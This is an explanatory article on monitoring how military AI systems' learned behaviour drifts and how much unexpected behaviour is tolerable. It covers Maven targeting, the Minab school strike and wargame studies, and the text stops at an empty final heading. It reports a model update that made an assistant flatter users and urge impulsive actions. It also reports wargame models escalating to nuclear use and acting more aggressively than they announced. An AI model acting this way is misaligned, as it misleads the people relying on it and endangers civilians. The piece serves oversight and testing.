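# Monitoring how the learned behaviour of AI systems changes in training and in use, and how much unexpected behaviour high-stakes settings can accept

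## What learned behaviour is and how it can change

Learned behaviour is what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does because of training or experience, rather than because a programmer specified it. Modern AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, get most of their behaviour this way. Developers choose the data and the training method, then test the system to find out what it does. They do not anticipate everything they find. The behaviour can also change later, during further training, when a supplier ships an update, or while people are using the system. Monitoring means detecting such changes and working out whether they matter.

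Whether unexpected behaviour matters depends on how the system is used. In military command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces), an unexpected output can contribute to a death or the escalation of a conflict. Armed forces that adopt learned systems therefore have to decide how much unexpected behaviour they will accept, and how they would notice if the amount changed.

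An imaginary headquarters uses a language model for two jobs. Every few hours, the model receives patrol logs, drone observations and translated intercepts, and writes a one-page summary. It then ranks the options that staff officers have drafted: watch a suspicious convoy for longer, move a unit to block it, or strike it. An officer reads the summary and the ranking, then decides. This use is close to current plans. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over several steps) for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes (Department of War, 2026).

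### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When text enters the network, every layer computes a new set of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next piece of text. Training changes the weights, but answering a question changes only the activations.

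The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written for policymakers, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's prediction is wrong. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of data or tasks. For the headquarters, that might be a few thousand old reports, each paired with an officer's summary.

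In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If officers give confident summaries higher scores, training will make the model write more confidently, whether or not the evidence supports it.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can compare different stages or return to an earlier one. Deployment means putting the finished model to use inside a larger system. At the headquarters, that system would also include standing instructions (the "system prompt"), an archive of past reports, a map database that the model can query, and perhaps a filter on its outputs. The difference between the model and the system around it is easy to overlook, and several of the changes described below affect only the system.

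### Variation, surprise and error

Nobody wrote code that tells the model how to weigh a strike against a delay, so testers have to find out how it behaves by observing it. They need more than one observation because AI systems typically show a range of behaviour under the same input conditions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards institute NIST.

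*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) provides a set of questions that separate kinds of unreliability, and four of them fit the headquarters well. Accuracy is the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given range of cases. Variability is whether the ranking differs when the same reports are submitted twice. Stability is whether the ranking stays the same after a small change, such as moving one timestamp by a minute. Robustness is whether performance declines gracefully on reports near or just beyond the limits of what the designers planned for. The paper's example is an imaginary air traffic control tool whose recommended landing order keeps changing. Controllers who cannot make sense of the changes may start ignoring the tool or follow it without understanding, so an unstable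 output can also change how people behave.

A system's behaviour is described by how often it does different things. A baseline records these frequencies for an approved version of the system. Behavioural drift is a change in them relative to that baseline, whatever the cause, so a single strange summary is not enough to count as drift.

The US Department of Defense defines emergent behaviour in DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which also sets rules for re-testing systems in service. The manual uses the term for unexpected behaviour that arises from "the interactions of simple components within a complex AI system" and that nobody explicitly programmed. Unexpected behaviour is a wider term for any learned behaviour that developers, testers or operators did not anticipate, whether harmful or useful and whatever its cause. For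 example, a model might misread a date format because its training data was mislabelled. If nobody anticipated the error, it is unexpected but not emergent, because it comes from the labels rather than from interactions between components.

The manual requires test teams to document unexpected or emergent behaviour, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The headquarters model is generative AI, so the definition is useful here but the procedures do not apply.

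An AI system's behaviour can be surprising without being an error. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights between AI pilots. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Human pilots in training must normally stay 500 feet apart and may not face off head-on. But the simulation left that safety rule out, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, and the rule would not apply in real combat anyway. The program had found a new tactic within the constraints its designers set. Whether the tactic counts as an error depends on where it is used, and it plainly would be one in a peacetime exercise with a human in the other aircraft.

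The same holds for the headquarters. If the model ranks first an option that the staff had drafted only as a formality, and the reasons for the ranking turn out to be good, that behaviour is unexpected and useful. Dropping the words "identity unconfirmed" from one summary in 500 is an error, possibly a lethal one, but it is expected if testers measured this rate before approving the model. A monitor that checks only for unusual outputs could flag the useful ranking and miss the error.

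### Four routes of change

**Training changes the weights.** A contractor might fine-tune the headquarters model every month on new reports and on officers' ratings of old summaries, aiming to improve how it handles local place names. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so its other behaviour can change too. An extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Repeating the training on the same data can also produce a different model, and the Department of Defense tells testers to allow for this.

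The contractor is in the best position to monitor this because it holds every checkpoint. It can compare the weights, record activations while each checkpoint processes a fixed set of test reports, and compare the outputs. Comparing weights shows for certain that something changed but much less about what changed, because nobody can tell from billions of small numerical shifts that the system now ranks strikes higher.

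Some systems could go on learning in the field, which makes the problem worse. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines an autonomous weapon that learned while fighting in the Caucasus that houses with certain features often hid snipers. Later, in Sana'a, it fires on a similar house and kills ten civilians. Scherer argues that officers would need to know what the individual weapon had learned, in addition to being trained on that type of weapon. By the same logic, if two headquarters start with identical models and fine-tune them on their own officers' ratings, the models will soon differ, and a baseline recorded at one headquarters will not describe the model at the other.

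**A supplier replaces or fine-tunes the model.** The weights change here too, but the user doesn't see it happen. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it much more inclined to please users, even by validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. It began restoring the earlier version three days after completing the release.

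At the headquarters, a change like this might show up as summaries that favour what the commander already seems to believe. If the staff reach the model only through a supplier's interface, they can monitor inputs and outputs but not weights or activations. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give them access to trained parameters, which would let them inspect more than inputs and outputs. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware, which can alter the weights without any training. Supplier changes may become routine because the Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. A baseline could therefore go out of date almost every time a supplier publishes a new version.

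**Changes to memory, context or tools can alter a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed.** A model's output depends on everything in its input, including instructions and stored material that the user never sees. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. A new instruction capped most final responses at 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026)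 reports that the model's weights never changed.

If an officer added the same word limit at the headquarters, every summary might lose its caveats. Comparing the model's weights before and after would not reveal the change, because the weights stay the same. The monitor needs a log of the complete input, including the system prompt, retrieved reports and tool results, alongside the outputs. With access to the model's internals, it could also detect the shift in activations that the different input causes. Tests have to run through the whole system as the staff use it. Anthropic's direct programming interface was unaffected throughout, so a customer who tested the model only that way would have seen no change.

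People can also make such changes without permission. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised modification. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that someone had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

**The world can change while the system stays the same.** An opponent starts moving weapons in civilian lorries, or reports from a new drone sensor use different terms for vehicles. The reports entering the headquarters no longer resemble those the developer used to train and test the model, a change called data drift. The model would still treat last year's reports the same way, but its rankings of current reports are wrong more often.

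A fixed set of old test reports cannot reveal this. The monitor has to compare current inputs with earlier ones, perhaps through the activations they produce, and compare outputs with what turned out to be true. Both comparisons have limits. Inputs can change harmlessly, as when reports mention snow more often in winter. Rao and colleagues find that correct answers to check against are often late, costly or missing in live use. For example, nobody can confirm that the summary was right if the convoy is never searched.

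The routes can overlap. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt, then restored the old model the next day. A few tests can help narrow down the cause of a change. If the bare model answers old test reports differently from before, someone has probably changed the model. If only the full system's answers differ, the cause is probably in its prompt, memory or tools. If neither has changed but results in the field are getting worse, a change in the world is the more likely cause. That last inference holds only if the tests cover the behaviour in question, and OpenAI's tests did not cover flattery.

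### False alarms and misses

Any monitor makes two kinds of mistake. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Suppose the headquarters model writes 10,000 summaries in a year, of which 100 contain a harmful error, and an automatic monitor checks them all. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
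|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 10/100, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 495/9,900, or 5%. Although both rates are fairly low, only 90 of the monitor's 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Testers call this percentage precision, and they call the share of harmful cases caught (here 90%) recall.

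Precision depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If 10 summaries in the year were harmful instead of 100, and both error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch about 9 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct, and officers might well stop reading them. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but lets more harmful summaries through.

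The miss rate is also the harder of the two to measure in service, because someone has to check summaries that the monitor passed. In the table, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged summaries are harmful, so an officer who checked 500 of the 9,415 at random would more likely than not find none of the 10.

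## What has been observed when AI supports military decisions

The main American example of AI supporting military decisions is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that started in 2017 and first used computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone video. The present system combines satellite images, other surveillance and intelligence reports, and staff use it to find and rank targets. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them in the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

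Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. Accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. If Claude ranks targets, a change in its behaviour can alter what aircraft strike first. The effect of a change would be harder to monitor through the final target list if Claude only points analysts to places worth examining.

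*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of targets struck on the campaign's first day at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, or about 340 a day. But software explains only part of the first day's total. Staff had apparently prepared much of the target list in advance, so striking 1,000 targets in a day doesn't mean that Maven found 1,000 new ones that day. After the tenth day, the pace fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and the original target list was probably running out, while new targets took time to identify and validate.

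The system's accuracy during the campaign is not public. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Military Times repeats figures from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures describe an older version, so they can't serve as a baseline for the system used in Iran.

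### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

Officials have confirmed little in public. In March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to show the US military had carried out the strike. The probable cause was an intelligence error. An official cited by KEYT, a Californian television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

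The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report based on anonymous sources. According to the report, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and commanders never saw the note. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

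AI's part in the strike remains disputed, and no official finding on it is public. In March, The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. According to EconoTimes's summary of an October Bloomberg report, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

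These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to correct a record, software may have passed the error on, and people then approved the strike. The accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give each step.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven may have worked just as its designers expected. The record described the building as a military facility, and the system treated it as one. Comparing Maven's behaviour with a baseline would have revealed no drift, and a monitor for unusual inputs would probably have detected nothing either, because the building had changed but the record had not. Detecting the error required information from outside the target database, such as the analyst's note or a current map. The Decoder reports that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag such discrepancies for human review.

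### Automation bias and the Patriot incidents

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. The overconfidence that Bloomberg's sources describe would be an example. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied this tendency in 9,000 adults from nine countries, who identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants were members of the public, so the effect's size may differ among trained staff working under pressure.

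Faster targeting leaves reviewers less time to question each target. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one after another, would have 86 seconds for each. Central Command had more people and probably reviewed many targets before the war, so this is not an estimate of the real review time. But it shows why a rule that a human must approve every strike is little evidence of careful checking. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

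Operators who trust behaviour they do not understand can make fatal mistakes, as an older case shows. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them according to programmed rules. It had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed as well. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

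On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, which gave the system potentially millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. Even a very low false alarm rate could therefore lead to deaths.

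In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) make a similar calculation for a system that inspects objects in pieces. If the system judges each image correctly 95% of the time, needs 30 images per object, and makes mistakes independently, it will make at least one mistake on 78.5% of objects.

Programmers wrote the classification rules that Patriot followed in 2003, so an engineer could have explained to the crew which flight paths would trigger them. A learned system may have no such rules to explain. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems also make different mistakes from people, so an officer's sense of when a human colleague is likely to be wrong may not apply to them. They conclude that a human presence or a formal right of veto does not amount to meaningful control.

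Even a correct output can mislead. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A test of Maven's detection accuracy would have counted this as a success because there was a vehicle, but it would not have measured whether the people inside posed a threat.

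### Simulated crises

Real operations are mostly secret, and nobody can run them again with a different model. Researchers have therefore tested language models in wargames, where they can repeat a crisis and change one thing at a time.

The studies from 2024 tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models control eight fictional countries. They ran the simulation ten times from each of three starting situations. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The base version of GPT-4 chose severe actions more often than the fine-tuned version, but a base model needs a different kind of prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

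*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The models also did not reflect differences between the people they were supposed to simulate, and telling a model that the players were pacifists made no significant difference.

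Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let five models answer in their own words and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent recommendations. For most, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the random variation between repeated runs did. In the terms introduced earlier, poor stability could be a bigger problem than variability.

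*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

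The table gives the share of games in which each model reached certain levels of escalation:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

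The percentages are less precise than they look. Each model appears 14 times in the data, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its appearances and GPT-5.2 in 9, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The effect of deadlines is harder to attribute to chance. Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a time limit. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one in six of its open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Either way, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model.

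Opponents in the game also made the mistake of using a model's earlier behaviour to predict what it would do near the deadline. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had built up a record of restraint by turn 18. On the next and final turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. The record was accurate, but it came from turns when the deadline was not yet pressing.

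Claude's behaviour also depended on the level of the crisis. Its low-level actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time. In the middle range of the escalation scale, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A test confined to minor crises would have made its announcements look reliable.

### From the game to the headquarters

These results may not apply directly to real operations, because the scenarios are invented and the prompts may have encouraged some of the aggression. For example, Payne told the models that one of the leaders was "unpredictable", which may explain why some of their reasoning treated unpredictability as an asset. One scenario stated that the opportunity to act might not come again. In Shrivastava's study, rewording alone could change the answers considerably, so a different script might have produced quite different rates of nuclear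 use.

The task also differs. Payne's models acted as heads of state, and their choices took effect at once, whereas Maven recommends targets to a staff and a commander decides. Officers and lawyers can reject a bad recommendation before it causes harm. The Minab strike is a reason not to rely too heavily on this difference, since several layers of human review apparently failed to catch an outdated record. Still, the rate of aggressive recommendations is not the same as the rate of aggressive actions, so Payne's results do not show that Claude would lead a real government to use nuclear weapons in 86% of crises.

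Differences between models may still matter even if the rates do not carry over to real crises. If two models consistently act differently when given the same instructions in the same invented crisis, the difference must come at least partly from the models themselves. A headquarters that replaces one with the other therefore cannot assume that its staff's experience with the old model still applies. The 30-day target for adopting new models could make this a frequent problem.

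There is less evidence of differences between successive versions of a model than between developers. Payne tested only one version from each company. The difference between the two forms of GPT-4 in Rivera's study shows that further training can change how a model escalates. But some tendencies may persist across versions. An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros covered nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Gemini was ruthless and OpenAI's models were highly cooperative. Later versions behaved in much the same way in the open-ended nuclear games.

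Which model escalates more can depend on the setting. GPT-5.2's median peak of escalation was far below Claude's in open-ended games but slightly above it in games with deadlines. The imaginary headquarters therefore cannot use a comparison from a nuclear wargame to predict which model will rank strikes higher as a response to a suspicious convoy. To find out, the staff would have to give both models the same patrol reports, including some that require a decision within minutes.

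## How much unexpected behaviour a military system can be allowed

Suppose the staff run that test and find that one of the two models is more likely to rank a strike first when time is short. Someone then has to decide whether the model is still good enough to use. That decision requires a tolerance, which is the rate and severity of unexpected behaviour that an authority accepts for a stated use. Some governments and organisations reject the idea of a tolerance for certain decisions about using force. Others accept one but disagree about how to set it.

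### Banning unpredictable weapons

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch, in its criticism of the Pentagon's 2023 policy on such weapons, asks for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to an international expert group on these weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

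Suppliers can set similar limits. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive action against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A practical advantage of a ban is that it can be applied without first estimating a tiny error rate. It also answers the moral objection to weapons that can target people by themselves, which António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called "morally repugnant". Someone who agrees with him would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

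The right definition of "unpredictable" is less clear. Nobody can predict every output of a learned system, just as nobody can predict every decision a young lieutenant makes. If the word refers to single outputs, a ban would cover practically every weapon that uses a neural network to choose targets, including one that shoots down incoming missiles. If it refers to how often a system does different things, testers can often predict that fairly well, but the ban would then need a threshold for how much unexpected behaviour is acceptable.

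The proposed bans would also not cover the imaginary headquarters, because an officer there approves each strike. Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that this approval makes less difference than it seems. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that has to hit 1,000 drones within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to authorise the fire. The operator formally approves every shot but cannot judge any of them. Campaigners specify "meaningful" control to exclude cases like this. One way to test whether control at the headquarters is meaningful is to plant errors in the model's output and count how many the officers catch.

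### Freezing the model

A less restrictive position would allow learned systems but forbid them to keep learning in the field. France's Defence Ethics Committee took a similar position in 2021, when it rejected weapons that can change their own rules for engaging targets beyond a set framework. Test results describe only the version tested, and Scherer's imaginary weapon had changed since testing by the time it reached Sana'a because it had kept learning in the Caucasus.

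Freezing the weights removes one cause of change, so a baseline stays useful for longer, but the prompt, the memory and the enemy's tactics can still change. Simpson points out that war is one of the fastest drivers of innovation, so the plans that succeed against an enemy keep changing.

An armed force can compromise by retraining the model in a laboratory and testing each new version before it enters service. US policy partly supports this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that no company be able to "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out a silent update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. But the memorandum also calls for making the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Because every new version needs new tests, the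 government can meet both requirements only if it can test very quickly.

### "Acceptable levels"

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, accepts some risk. It aims to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody intended to target. The 2023 version defines minimising as reducing the probability and consequences of such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures. He led the group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012.

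The directive also ties the amount of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which is reasonable. The Patriot incidents show why zero unintended engagements is a poor target for some weapons. A battery could avoid shooting down friendly jets by never firing, but then it would stop no enemy missiles.

Human Rights Watch replies that it may be right for a weapon never to engage if it targets people or lacks meaningful human control. It also objects to a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. If a weapon hits its intended target, a building, and also destroys the water supply next door, the old wording clearly covers that damage, but the new wording may not. A Pentagon official told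 civil society groups at a briefing that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

The strike on the Minab school would be hard to classify under the new wording. Commanders apparently meant to hit that building, but they believed it was a military facility. If such a strike does not count as unintended, a system could recommend many of them and remain within its tolerance. A headquarters therefore has to define a harmful action before it can limit the number of them, and the definition should include strikes that hit the intended building because of a mistake about what it was.

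The directive doesn't set an acceptable level. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set, which Scharre expected to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon must be. The directive also calls for tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, whereas the 2012 version required testers to ensure that they would. Human Rights Watch and Scharre both regard the new phrase as weaker. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave, but "sufficient", like "acceptable", is vague without a number.

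All this wording may change, because the June 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that a rapid revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents, in the hope that an ally would then restrict US access to its bases or airspace. Such manipulation is a problem for any tolerance stated as an average, because an error that occurs in one ordinary case out of 100,000 will occur far more often if an opponent discovers which input triggers it.

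The headquarters model is probably outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to software that selects targets and directs the weapons that strike them, but only if it can do this without further human intervention. A model that ranks options for an officer would still be exempt, even though its errors can lead to the same strikes.

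### When surprise is useful

The Lieber Institute essay *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, by the researcher Daniel Trusilo, argues that unpredictability can also make a system more reliable. Each drone in a swarm may respond to the others in ways that nobody can predict in detail, which can make the swarm harder to defend against and more likely to achieve its objective. Trusilo concludes that critics and supporters of swarms can both be right, because they are assessing different levels of the system.

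The risk to bystanders usually depends on how individual drones behave. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones attacks a radar site and needs 80 of them to arrive. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of going astray, the swarm is practically certain to succeed, but an average of five drones go astray per mission, and each could hit a house. The swarm would score almost perfectly on a test that recorded only whether it destroyed the radar.

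Simpson gives a different argument for allowing surprising behaviour. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, faced the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Later commentators credited the move with winning the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI advice in military headquarters to show it too. For example, a model might recommend sending a tank into a town where commanders would normally send infantry. An army that rejected all such advice would lose much of the advantage AI could offer.

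When a system's recommendation contradicts the usual principles, a commander cannot use those principles to tell whether it is brilliant or terrible. According to Simpson, the commander can then rely only on the system's general record, and a record from exercises is an imperfect guide because the real enemy did not take part in them. An army cannot practise war the way AlphaGo's successor practised Go, by playing 4.9 million games against itself under fixed rules and with a clear winner each time.

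Surprising plans also move risk from some people to others. Simpson accepts autonomous weapons only if the risk to non-combatants is lower than it would be from a force without them, and as low as technology allows. The same condition would suit headquarters advice, where it would rule out a plan that protects soldiers by putting villagers in greater danger.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, propose a way to act on advice that nobody fully understands. Several independently developed AI systems would analyse the same problem. If they agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate. The idea comes from field artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations match. One drawback is that only one of the systems might produce a plan like Move 37. This would count as a disagreement, and the staff would again have to decide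 whether to act on advice they didn't fully understand.

By contrast, Australian defence researchers Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) suggest in *Case Study* that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be more appropriate if it is closer to the way people are supposed to make decisions. They examined the ethical risks of an imagined command and control system, modelled largely on a real prototype. In a 2018 exercise, that prototype allowed one operator to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, work that would normally take about 68 people. An operator managing that many vehicles has little time to make sense of strange advice.

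### Comparing machines with people

Simpson's condition compares a force that has the system with one that does not, so it can justify a tolerance well above zero. If officers without the model misread one report in 200 and officers using it misread one in 400, then refusing the model means accepting twice as many errors. A fair comparison requires both groups to work on the same reports under the same time pressure. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because officers may become less careful when they use it.

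An average error rate, however, does not show how many errors happen at once. People tend to make different mistakes, while many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. In a hypothetical force with 100 headquarters, each headquarters judges one ambiguous radar report a day. Human analysts are wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another. Across the whole force they make about one error a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. The model is wrong 0.5% of the time, which averages half an error a day. But in the worst case all its copies fail together, producing 100 wrong judgements on about one day in every 200.

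A hundred false reports of an attack could be much more dangerous if they came on one day than if they were spread over several months, because each would seem to confirm the others. A tolerance for errors should therefore limit how many copies of a system may fail together, as well as the average error rate.

Real cases are usually less extreme than this example, because headquarters receive different reports and a language model's answers vary even when the input is the same. Human errors can be linked too, as when everyone who reviews a target consults the same outdated record. Copies of a model also have one advantage. A developer who finds a fault in one can correct it in all of them, which takes less time than retraining 100 teams of analysts.

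Shared errors also make the cross-check that Hill and Blair propose less reliable. If three systems are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one case in a million. If 10% of each system's errors instead come from a source that affects all three, such as the target database, they will be wrong together in about one case in 1,000. Buying models from three companies does little to help if all three models use the same records.

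### From a tolerance to an error rate

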